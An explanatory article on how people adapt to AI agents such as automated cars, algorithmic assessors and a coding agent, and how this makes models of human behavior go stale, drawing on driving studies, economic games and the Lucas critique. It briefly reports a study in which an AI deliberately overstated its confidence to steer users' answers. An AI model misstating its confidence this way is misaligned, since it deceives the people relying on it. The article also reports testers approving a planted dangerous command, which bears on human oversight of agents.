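# Mutual modeling failures between AI agents and the people who adapt to them

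## People and AI agents that predict each other

An AI agent that works among people needs to predict what they will do, and those people also form expectations about the agent and act on them. Mutual modeling failures happen when one side changes and the other side's predictions are no longer accurate, or when one side misunderstands why the other behaves as it does.

A mutual modeling failure can occur at a four-way stop when an automated car and a human driver arrive at the same moment. The driver has learned from earlier encounters that these cars always wait, so she correctly expects this one to wait and barely slows down. The car predicts her movements with a model trained on recordings of ordinary traffic. The drivers in those recordings had never met an automated car, and in a tie they slowed, looked across and hesitated. The car therefore predicts that she will hesitate too, and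 it is wrong because the way automated cars always wait has changed how she drives.

The driver's half of this scene is close to life. Katherine Bindley, a Wall Street Journal reporter, described the early manners of Waymo's robotaxis in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025): in a tie at a four-way stop, "they will always let you go". Designers have made automated cars cautious on purpose, according to Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet (2026), in *Relational Archetypes*, because the cars cannot fully capture the complexity of human settings. (They also suggest that automated cars are one type of AI agent, so lessons from the road may carry over to agents that sort email or write code.)

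An agent can also predict people badly when neither has adapted to the other. *Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google*, in The Irish Times, describes a 2009 test in which a Google car could not get through a four-way stop because it kept waiting for the human drivers to stop completely. A better model of ordinary drivers might have fixed that. The driver who barely slows down is a harder problem, because the car in that case already has a good model of ordinary drivers.

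### The loop

The process runs in four steps:

1. Engineers record how people behave.
2. A learning algorithm fits a human model to the recordings.
3. An agent acts on the model's predictions.
4. People watch the agent and change what they do.

After the fourth step, some of the behavior recorded in the first step has disappeared. If the engineers record again, they capture people's responses to the old agent. Once they build a new agent on that data, people respond to the new agent instead.

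A human model is the part of an AI system that predicts what people will do, usually learned from recorded behavior. It may be a separate program that forecasts where a pedestrian will walk, or it may be an implicit part of a larger network. Adaptation is a lasting change in a person's behavior in response to what they believe an AI system does. For example, a driver who no longer slows down for a certain make of car has adapted, while one who brakes because a car has swerved is only reacting. Because the belief can be wrong, people can adapt to something the system does not do.

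The change is often toward a best response, the action that serves someone best given what they expect the other party to do. The best response is to go if the other car always yields and to wait if it never does. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, had fifty New York drivers meet both kinds of car in a virtual-reality simulator, along with a third whose yielding decisions came from a neural network trained on encounters between two human drivers. Using the same experiment, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, fitted separate equations for each type of car to predict a driver's acceleration from the recent positions of both vehicles. At a junction where neither side had a clear right of way, drivers accelerated early with the always-yielding car and held back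 with the other two.

Those are reactions within a single encounter, so they do not establish adaptation. But they do mean that how people drive depends on which car is coming the other way, so a model cannot learn it as one fixed behavior. Broaddus and colleagues use the term "response map" for any rule that links what a driver does to the states of both vehicles. They avoid calling the responses "best" because, they say, assumptions of optimality are known to be idealistic. People's responses therefore don't have to be optimal to make a model of their behavior obsolete.

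Yang and colleagues found that drivers showed less stress and hesitation with the car trained on human encounters, which behaved in familiar ways, than with the two rigid policies. Data from before automation can apparently be used to train a car for first encounters with drivers. But each driver completed only twelve drives, in sessions designed to last no more than an hour, which left little time for habits to form.

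Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and found only 11 that observed people beyond a single episode. Seven studied co-adaptation, in which a person and an AI system each change in response to the other over repeated encounters. For traffic, the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that long-run data on how drivers and automated cars adjust to each other do not yet exist at scale. Researchers also sometimes use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, according to Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*.

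### Four ways the predictions fail

At the four-way stop, the car's model of human drivers is out of date. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. One symptom is a loss of calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose that in each of 1,000 encounters, the model gives a 10% chance that the other driver will enter the junction without pausing. If 100 of the drivers do so, the model is calibrated on those encounters. Once drivers have learned that the car waits, perhaps 400 of the next 1,000 enter without pausing. The model still gives 10%, so it is now off by 30 percentage points.

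The person's model of the agent can also be wrong, for instance after a software update. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, describes Marc Schreiber walking through a San Francisco crosswalk in front of a Waymo, which began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared the front of the car. "I was taken off guard," he said. He expected the car to behave like the Waymos he had known before, but Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt busy streets.

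In other cases, the agent mistakes a strategic act for a sincere one. Hospitals use models to predict which patients are likely to return soon after discharge, and patients rated high-risk may get extra follow-up care. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) describes how a patient who knows this might exaggerate their symptoms at the discharge interview. The model treats the answers as facts about the patient's health, but they partly reflect the patient's wish to be rated high-risk.

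In the remaining kind of failure, the agent mistakes behavior it caused for a fixed trait of the person. For example, a lending model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate. The payments strain the borrower's budget, and the borrower defaults. Fybish and Susnjak call this a classic self-fulfilling prophecy. The bank's records now show a risky borrower and a correct forecast, although the same person might have repaid at a lower rate.

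This failure is harder to catch than an outdated model because it may not show up as an error. If a model predicts that drivers will hesitate and they no longer do, the mistake will be visible in fresh recordings. But new data on the lender's borrowers will only confirm its view of them. The same could happen on the road. A car that always waits would record many drivers pushing ahead of it, and a model trained on those records might class them as aggressive people, even though they give way to everyone else.

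### How this differs from ordinary drift

Data become outdated for many reasons unrelated to any model, such as a city lowering a speed limit or electric scooters appearing. Machine-learning researchers use the term concept drift for any change over time in the process that generates the data. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish drift that comes from outside the model from drift caused by the model's own use. For example, an ageing population changes a hospital's data whatever software the hospital runs, but a system that sorts incoming patients by urgency may itself alter when patients arrive.

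Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, call the outside kind intrinsic drift and the model-made kind performative drift. Under performative drift, the distribution of the next data depends on which model is deployed now. Under intrinsic drift, a team can collect new data, retrain, and be up to date until the world moves again. When the model causes the drift, the repair itself can move the data. (Theorists study this dependence under the name performative prediction.)

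Records from before deployment do not reveal how strong the effect will be. A toy equation makes the difficulty plain. Let a driver's behavior be

$$y = bx + ca$$

where $x$ is the road situation, $a$ is what the automated car does, and $c$ is how strongly drivers respond to it. In recordings made before the car existed, $a$ is zero in every row. Those recordings can fix $b$, but $c = 0$, $c = 2$ and $c = -5$ all fit them equally well. *Algometrics* (2026), a paper on forecasting in places such as financial markets where algorithms act on their own forecasts, proves a result of this kind for a simple linear model of feedback. Every value of the feedback coefficient yields the same passive history, and different values yield different errors after deployment. A good score on historical data is thus an answer to a different question. The paper's way out is data that contain interventions, such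 as randomized exposure to the algorithm's actions, or a simulator with a calibrated response.

Monitoring for drift after deployment has limits. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) shows with simulated data that accuracy can fall while the inputs look the same as before. At the four-way stop, cars might approach at their usual speeds, and only the drivers' final decision would differ. Gower-Winter and colleagues also note that when a standard detector raises an alarm, it does not show whether the model or something else caused the change.

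Their own detector works like a controlled experiment. It divides the range of an input into bands and assigns each band a prediction, regardless of what a trained model would predict, then swaps the assignments after a set number of cases. If cases become more or less common in whichever bands have a particular prediction, the predictions are influencing the data. In simulations with no such influence, the method still raised an alarm in up to 20% of runs. It also requires the operator to make some predictions without regard to accuracy, which is tolerable for film recommendations but much less so for a self-driving car at a junction.

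### The Lucas critique

Economists met the same problem decades earlier. By the 1970s governments were using large statistical models to compare policies, and the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, a paper of 1976, argued that these comparisons were invalid even where the models forecast well. He wrote the standard model as

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

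Here $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ is policy and other outside forces, $\varepsilon$ is random shocks, and $\theta$ is the set of parameters economists estimate from past data. To evaluate a policy, they substituted it for $x$, held $\theta$ fixed, and computed the result. But $\theta$ summarizes the decisions of consumers and firms, which depend partly on the policy they expect. If $\lambda$ describes the policy rule, the parameters are $\theta(\lambda)$, and they change when the rule changes.

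His best-known example concerns the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In Lucas's version, sellers see the price of their own product at once but have to guess at the general price level. When all prices rise faster than expected, each seller mistakes part of the rise for higher demand for their own goods, and produces more. Output then follows

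$$\text{output} - \text{normal output} = k \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

Suppose $k$ is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal. An economist with data from such a period will find a steady relation between inflation and output, and may advise the government to hold inflation at 4% permanently. Once people expect 4%, the term in brackets is zero and the extra output disappears. The slope $k$ can also change, because sellers who have lived through erratic inflation learn to read less into any one price change.

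The errors can be large. Lucas analyzed the investment tax credit, which lets firms subtract part of the cost of new equipment from their taxes. Leading work of the time treated any such credit as permanent, but firms that expect it to end have a reason to buy equipment sooner. Assuming a 14% cost of capital and 15% depreciation, Lucas calculated that a credit has about seven times the effect when firms believe it is fleeting as the same credit has when they believe it is permanent. For a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one, the factor was about 4.5. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and expected more realistic delays to reduce that figure somewhat.

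Forecasters at the time often refitted their equations and adjusted them for recent errors, and Lucas agreed that this worked for the next few quarters. He thought the equations drifted partly because people adapted and partly for unrelated reasons, such as technological change. Frequent refitting kept up with both kinds of drift but could not predict the effects of an untried policy. Similarly, a model of human drivers that engineers update every month may track their behavior closely under the current software but predict poorly how they will behave under the next version.

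The comparison has limits, because Lucas's firms and consumers optimize and his calculations assume that they understand the policy rule. He thought that if a government changed policy without announcing it, the public's response would be unsystematic and impossible to forecast. He concluded that policy makers who want to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". Keynesian economists questioned whether the critique explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s.

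Others have replied that modest changes are safe. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) repeats an argument from the 2000s that the public may take a long time to notice a small enough policy change, and that the old estimates hold until then. This would favor small updates to an AI agent over large ones. But how small an update must be depends on how closely people are watching, and a pedestrian in front of a moving car watches closely. After the Waymo pulled away behind him, Schreiber's next thought was that the company had changed the programming.

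## How people learn an AI system's habits and act on them

In a few seconds in the crosswalk, Schreiber noticed the machine, formed a belief about its rule and tested that belief. Those are most of the steps by which people learn a machine's habits. Someone who meets the same kind of machine every day repeats them until the new expectation becomes a habit. Researchers have mostly studied the steps separately, in online experiments that take a few minutes, so the evidence is better for the early steps than for habit formation.

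### Noticing the machine

People respond to an AI system only if they believe one is there. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants played five economic games, with a language model sometimes deciding in place of the other player. When participants knew this, they made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games. According to Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, they behaved normally when they were unsure whether a program was deciding.

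People can believe an algorithm is assessing them without being told so. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, surveyed 1,421 job applicants who had taken a game-based test from Equalture, a hiring-software company that had not told them whether a person or an algorithm would judge the results. On a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm), the average guess was 4.69. Applicants who suspected an algorithm more strongly also reported adjusting their behavior more, but the correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion accounts for little of the variation in reported adjustment.

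### Forming a belief about its rule

People have expectations about a particular machine before they have any experience with it. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) measured these expectations in *Algorithm exploitation*, using games that paid real money. In their Trust game, the first player can either stop, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first. Each point was worth two cents. Some of the 403 participants played with another person, and the rest played with an AI agent that the instructions described as being developed to reason similarly to humans. The description was fair, because the agent cooperated exactly as often as human players had.

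Three more games followed, with about 200 participants each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, both players choose at the same time, and each earns more by defecting if the other cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, a player who defects on a cooperator earns more than the cooperator but less than if both had cooperated.

| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected the human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate |
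|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

The simplest explanation for the gap is that people expected the AI to be kind and felt freer to take advantage of it. Distrust does not explain the gap, because people had about the same expectations of both kinds of partner, and second players in the Trust game already knew that the first player had cooperated. Nor does a wish to beat the machine, since people would then have defected on the AI in the Stag Hunt too, and few did. In another game, where the partner took a risk on the participant's behalf with nothing extra to gain, 43% of participants repaid a human and 22% repaid an AI. Those who did not repay their partner felt less guilty if it was an AI.

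The Trust result is very unlikely to be chance, but the gaps in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken pass the usual 5% threshold only because Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. This is defensible because they had predicted the direction. Each person played only once, so the results describe people's starting attitude rather than anything they learned.

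That attitude alone is enough to make a model of human behavior inaccurate. A model trained on games between people would predict that 75% of second players cooperate. But only 34% would have cooperated with an AI agent relying on that model, even though the agent behaved just like the people in the training data.

People's willingness to cooperate with AI also varies by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with the 604 Americans from the earlier work, using the same Trust and Prisoner's Dilemma games with translated instructions. In the Trust game, 56% of second players in Japan cooperated with the AI and 66% with a human, a difference that chance could explain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two rates were almost identical. Japanese participants who had exploited a cooperative AI rated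 their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

The researchers' conclusion that exploitation is absent in Japan is a little too strong for their data. They had expected to find it in both countries. Across both games, 61% of the relevant Japanese participants cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human, and the margin of error allows for a sizeable gap. The evidence for a difference between the countries is stronger, but most of that difference comes from the Trust game.

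People also form beliefs about what an AI system will favor. Goergen and colleagues suspected that job applicants expect an AI to reward logic over feeling, and ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants to test whether applicants act on that expectation. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college and read that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. Those who expected an AI described an approach that was 0.44 standard deviations more analytical, a small to medium effect. They also believed much more strongly that their assessor gave weight to analytical qualities.

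In another of the studies, a baseline group who described themselves without being assessed averaged 5.42 out of 7 for analytical approach. People who expected a human assessor averaged 5.60, and those who expected an AI averaged 5.85. When participants returned at least four days later, those given a different assessor changed their answers accordingly. If an employer had accepted everyone above 6, 27% of participants would have been accepted with an AI assessor but not with a human one.

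The effect was smaller when something was at stake. Nearly 1,800 people ranked eight of their own attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, in the hope of joining a paid research pool. The ranks of the four analytical attributes could add up to between 10 and 26, with a lower total meaning that people put those attributes nearer the top. The median total was 16 when an algorithm was judging and 18 when a person was. A trial on Upwork, a freelancing site, found a difference in the same direction among 278 applicants for an event-planning job, but the researchers could not guarantee random assignment.

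None of these participants had seen how the AI scored anyone, so they adapted to how they imagined it worked. Their belief may well be false, since an AI assessor can also score warmth or intuition. An assessor that takes their answers at face value makes the same mistake as the hospital model whose patients exaggerate their symptoms.

### Testing the belief

People can correct such beliefs with feedback, sometimes quickly. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, studied how people learn to read an AI's stated confidence. In each of 50 trials, their 200 participants saw a one-second animation of colored dots, followed by an AI's answer about which color had the most dots and its confidence from 0 to 100%. They then judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. Each correct judgment earned one cent. Participants didn't know that the colors had equal numbers of dots, so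 they could do well only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the task. In the standard version, its confidence was usually above 50% when it was right and below 50% when it was wrong. In two others, the numbers were shifted up or down to make the AI overconfident or underconfident. In the last version, they were reversed, so high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

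| AI's stated confidence | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with a shifted scale as with the standard one. A perfect observer would have reached 97% accuracy. Many people never mastered the reversed scale, and 44% of that group were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in the other groups.

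To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers fitted a model with two quantities that change from trial to trial. If $c$ is the AI's stated confidence and $v$ is the person's own estimate that the AI is right, then

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is baseline trust, which raises or lowers every estimate, and $w$ is how much weight the person gives to the stated confidence. After each trial the person compares the estimate with the outcome $g$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both:

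$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g - v), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g - v)\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set the size of the adjustment and can differ between trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong.

Participants started with $b$ at about 0.60 and $w$ at about 0.69. When the AI reported 50% confidence, the second term was zero, and they put its chance of being right at about 65%. Suppose an overconfident AI reports 80% and is wrong. The person had put its chance of being right at about 83%, so the error is −0.83. In the group with the overconfident AI, the learning rate for trust after a wrong answer was 0.46, so $b$ falls from 0.60 to 0.22. The next time the AI reports 50%, the person gives it a 55% chance of being right. After 50 trials, the group's average $b$ was −1.9, which corresponds to a 13% chance. The overconfident AI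 was in fact nearly always wrong when it reported 50%.

To read the reversed scale correctly, a person needs a negative $w$. People who learned the reversed scale reached −2.15 on average. The others ended near zero, so they had stopped relying on the AI's confidence but had not begun to read it backwards. Their learning rate for $w$ after the AI's mistakes was about one thirtieth of the learners' rate.

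The model matched 75% of individual judgments. The task was easier than most real ones because feedback was immediate and the AI's pattern never changed. Someone who takes an AI's advice on a medical question or an investment may wait months to learn whether it was right, or may never find out.

Feedback also matters when a system exploits people's trust to help them. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used data on how people responded to an AI's advice to build a model of their behavior. They then used the model to choose how the AI should misstate its confidence to make people's final answers as accurate as possible. Making the AI sound surer than it was improved the results. But participants never found out whether each answer was right, so they could not learn that the AI's stated confidence was inflated. The people in Li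 and Steyvers's experiment learned to discount an overconfident AI in about nine minutes. The benefit would therefore probably shrink among users who can check the answers, and the model would no longer accurately describe how they respond to the advice.

### Settling into a habit

Some of the best evidence for a lasting change comes from people who thought they were teaching an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the split, with rejection leaving both with nothing. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from people and half from an AI. Some knew their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session.

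These participants rejected more of the offers below $4. In the first experiment, with 217 people, the reported statistics imply a difference of roughly 0.36 standard deviations. In the second, with 339 people, the difference was between 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations, and it was just as large among participants who were training an AI that only other people would meet. Rejecting an unfair offer cost a participant at most 15 cents. Participants treated offers from an AI and offers from a human alike. Several earlier studies of the game found otherwise, perhaps because participants in these experiments saw only a plain silhouette of either partner.

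*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with this game. The researchers invited participants back for a second session, in which everyone knew that their answers would not train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected unfair offers more often than those who had not, and the researchers concluded that the new behavior had become habitual. An AI trained on the first session would have learned from people who were behaving differently because they knew they were training it. Even the second session would not have shown how they behaved before they knew about the training.

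Strategization means acting to influence what an algorithm will do later, and not only for the immediate result. It is unclear how much the participants here did this. They did not know how the AI would learn from their choices, and Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, suggested in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) that "they could just be taking the easy way out" by following a natural urge to reject unfair offers. A follow-up, *Do people think fast or slow when training AI* (2025), tested a case in which the two motives favored opposite choices. Its participants trained an AI that would later answer proposals, so someone who wanted money had a reason to accept low offers to teach the AI to do the same, but the participants rejected them.

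People can also teach an AI to behave worse. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

### Novelty and the experimenter's wording

Telling people that they are playing an AI also hints at the purpose of the experiment, and Treiman's design is open to this objection. On every trial, the training group saw a picture of a webcam and a note that the offer would train an AI, while the control group saw neither. The webcam picture may make people feel watched, whatever they think about training. The return session partly answers the objection, because the instructions then said that no training would take place. But participants may have repeated their earlier choices to be consistent.

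To test the wording, Karpus and colleagues ran the Trust game with 422 more people and Chicken with 214, replacing the sentence about human-like reasoning. Half read that the AI earned money for an institution, and half read nothing about how it reasoned. The Trust result replicated. In Chicken, more people cooperated than before, partly because they exploited the AI somewhat less and partly, the researchers believe, because people were generally more cautious and cooperative during the pandemic.

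In the job-application studies, Goergen and colleagues asked some participants to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. These participants ranked their attributes much as they would have for a human judge. Others read that it was a misjudgment to think algorithms ignore emotion, and had to explain why. They presented themselves as less analytical than people who had a human judge. These results support the claim that beliefs about AI drive the behavior. They also mean that a few sentences can reverse the effect, so its direction outside the laboratory will depend on what applicants have recently heard about AI.

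The results of the confidence experiment are the hardest to attribute to wording. Participants were not told how accurate the AI was or what its confidence meant, and the four groups differed only in the numbers they saw, so the differences in what they learned to do must have come from those numbers.

Novelty is harder to rule out in a short experiment. If people shifted toward analytical answers because AI was unfamiliar, the shift should be weaker among those who use AI every day. Goergen and colleagues checked this in a sample of 1,166 people chosen to match the US population, and found that neither daily use nor knowledge of AI made a significant difference. The shift was stronger among younger people. These results don't fully rule out novelty, because people who use a chatbot every day may never have faced an AI recruiter.

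### Experience with a coding agent

Records of real use can show whether behavior returns to normal once the novelty wears off. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Until August 2026 it asked for permission before each action by default, though users could turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong.

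The change grew gradually with experience, which is the opposite of a novelty effect. Anthropic interprets this as trust building steadily, but notes that some users may just have been adjusting the settings to suit themselves. Selection is also a problem, since people who distrust an agent are unlikely to use it 750 times.

Later figures suggest that some of this trust is inattention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is not careless in itself. To see what people would miss, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5%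 after 50 or more requests. (Unless the timing was random, the testers who had seen many requests may also have been the ones who worked fastest.)

Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to the product. The company had seen users stop reading its approval requests, so it removed most of those requests. Since August 14, new sessions on most of its individual and team plans have started by default in a mode where a second AI system reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. A user model trained on the old approval clicks would now wrongly treat reflexive clicks as agreement, and it would predict a decision that many users no longer have to make.

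## What human drivers do around automated vehicles

Anthropic could trace how people changed as they gained experience with its coding agent because it had records of their sessions. Traffic researchers rarely have such records. An automated car's sensors follow another driver for only a few seconds, and the recording doesn't show how many automated cars that driver had met before. Most studies therefore compare how people drive near automated cars and near ordinary ones. Some found that people leave automated cars less room, others found that they leave more, and several found no difference.

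### Field tests with a few drivers

In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) asked 18 men to drive their own cars along a quiet road in the Netherlands, where each met the same Toyota Prius ten times. In some runs the Prius looked ordinary, and in others it had a fake laser scanner on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on the side. The same professional drove it at the same speeds either way, so any difference in the participants' behavior should come from their beliefs about the car and not from its movements.

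Each run began with a test of gap acceptance, a driver's decision about whether the space ahead of an approaching vehicle is large enough to enter. The participant waited in a parking lot beside the road while the Prius approached at 40 km/h, and lowered his hand when he would no longer have pulled out in front of it. The time the Prius still needed to reach him was his critical gap, the smallest gap he would accept. Participants gave significantly smaller critical gaps for the "self-driving" Prius. (For safety they never actually pulled out, so the test measured intentions.)

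The participants met the "self-driving" Prius six times, and before the last three they read a short text about it. One version said the car "tends to avoid risks by driving very safely", and the other warned that it could not always detect its surroundings. Among those who read the favorable text, the average critical gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds, so they would have pulled out with the Prius about 14 meters closer. They also left less room when they pulled back in after overtaking it, about 1.3 seconds compared with 1.7 in runs before anyone had read a text. The warning had no significant effect. Participants said they had felt safe because a driver was sitting in the car.

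The sticker made no overall difference to how closely people followed the Prius. Half of them kept further back from the "self-driving" version and half came closer. Soni and colleagues suggest that the sticker's effect depends on who has to keep the distance. A driver who pulls in ahead of another car relies on that car to brake, so he has to judge how it will react, while a driver who follows controls the distance himself. This is plausible, but the GPS receivers could be off by four meters, about a quarter of a second at the speed they were driving, so a small change in following distance could have gone unnoticed.

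Earlier field tests looked only at following and measured headway, the time between one vehicle and the next. Rahmati and colleagues (2019) and Mahdinia and colleagues (2021) each tested nine drivers in the United States, and according to Soni and colleagues, both found slightly smaller headways and smoother driving behind an automated car. The smoothness may have nothing to do with beliefs, since someone behind a car that rarely brakes hard has less reason to brake hard. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) reports that the automated car in Mahdinia's test copied a human driver's speeds in one condition and chose its own in the other.

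Zhao and colleagues (2020) tested ten drivers in China and found, according to Chung and colleagues' summary, that they responded differently to an automated car only when they could recognize it. Drivers who believed in the technology followed the automated car more closely, skeptics stayed further back, and those with no strong view drove as usual. Each group contained only a handful of people. Still, the result offers one explanation for the even split among the Dutch drivers, because opposite changes can cancel out in an average.

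### A labeled car on Maryland highways

In *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026) used a similar disguise on thousands of drivers who did not know about the experiment. Working for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety agency, they drove a Cadillac around a loop of Maryland highways in 2019. The car was either unmarked or covered in "self-driving" signs, with a lit roof panel that read "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF". The researcher at the wheel either steered by hand at up to 5 mph above the speed limit, or kept their hands out of sight while a driver-assistance system held the lane and the exact limit. The team made eight trips with each of the six combinations of appearance and driving style.

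An observer in the back seat of the Cadillac watched 3,758 drivers pass, while radar and a camera system measured the distances to vehicles behind and ahead. Drivers counted as tailgating if they followed less than one second behind the Cadillac for at least 20 seconds, and as cutting in if they changed lanes and ended up less than 0.6 seconds ahead of it.

| Nearby drivers who | No signs | "Automation OFF" | "Automation ON" |
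|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the car for over 2 seconds while passing | 2.9% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| Looked surprised while passing | 0.1% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| Moved a lane further away while passing | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Tailgated, out of all who followed | 11.1% | 14.1% | 10.2% |
| Cut in, out of all who entered the lane ahead | 11.8% | 12.7% | 14.3% |

Drivers also took longer to pass the labeled car, between 5.5 and 6 seconds on average compared with about 4.5 for the unmarked one. Much of the difference looks like curiosity, since no company was testing automated cars in the area at the time and people in 28 of the passing vehicles appeared to be taking pictures. A model trained on these recordings would predict that drivers linger beside automated cars, and it would go out of date once the curiosity faded.

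Neither tailgating nor cut-ins differed significantly between the labeled and the unmarked car, but the labels may still have affected cut-ins. If each lane change counts as an independent event, the margin of error runs from about two percentage points fewer cut-ins for the labeled car to about five points more. A five-point increase from a base of 12% would matter to a company that has to plan for cut-ins.

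Drivers tailgated less behind the "ON" sign than behind the "OFF" sign, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. Jenness and colleagues take this, together with the difference in surprised faces, as evidence that people responded to the sign's message as well as to an odd-looking car. The tailgating data came from radar, so they do not depend on the observer, who knew which sign was lit and judged surprise by eye. But the "ON" versus "OFF" comparison was one of many, and a test across all six combinations found no significant difference in tailgating. The rate for the unmarked car falls between the other two, so it is hard to say whether "ON" made people keep their distance or "OFF" brought them closer.

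### Traffic recorded by automated cars

Automated cars record the vehicles around them, which gives researchers far more encounters than any field test but no control over who meets whom. Lyft's data come from 20 automated cars that drove a fixed route for four months, according to *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (2025). *Assessing Markov Property in Driving Behaviors* (2025) reports more than 70,000 car-following trajectories in the cleaned-up version. Zhang, Masoud and Masoud (2023) used the Lyft data along with older recordings of ordinary traffic. According to Chung and colleagues, Zhang's team found that people kept shorter and steadier headways behind an automated car than behind a human driver.

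*Sharing the Road*, by Huang, Wen and colleagues, used Waymo's public data to compare 229 highway clips of a person following a Waymo with 1,246 of a person following another human driver. People followed the Waymo more closely when the vehicle in front was moving at less than about 42 km/h and less closely when it was moving at more than about 103 km/h. Between those speeds there was no reliable difference. A study that pooled all speeds could therefore find shorter distances, longer distances or no difference, depending on how congested its roads were. People who passed a Waymo also left 0.78 meters more space to the side, although this estimate comes from only 63 passes.

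In contrast to their caution at high speed, drivers typically left smaller gaps when cutting in ahead of a Waymo than ahead of a human driver. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins ahead of a Waymo with 3,172 ahead of human drivers nearby. Its definition of a cut-in is looser than the one used in Maryland and covers lane changes up to 25 meters ahead. The median gap was 7.58 meters ahead of a Waymo and 9.57 meters ahead of a human driver. In a subset with similar speeds, the difference shrank only slightly, with medians of 7.51 and 9.25 meters. However, cut-ins under five meters were less common ahead of a Waymo (9.1%) than ahead of a human driver (14.4%).

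Alhuraish and colleagues consider whether drivers are taking advantage of a car that they know will make room, or have correctly learned that it brakes reliably and so feel safe with less space. They think the speeds support the first explanation, because drivers cutting in front of a Waymo were typically 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h when cutting in front of a human driver. But a car that cuts in at a higher speed is pulling away, which makes a short gap less dangerous, so a careful driver might accept it.

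The paper's distances are also inconsistent. It gives a median of 12.1 meters for the smallest separation during cut-ins on a Waymo, which is larger than the separation it reports for a single moment of the lane change. The smallest separation cannot be the larger of the two, so at least one of the measures does not match its definition. Another team needs to confirm the two-meter difference before anyone builds it into a car.

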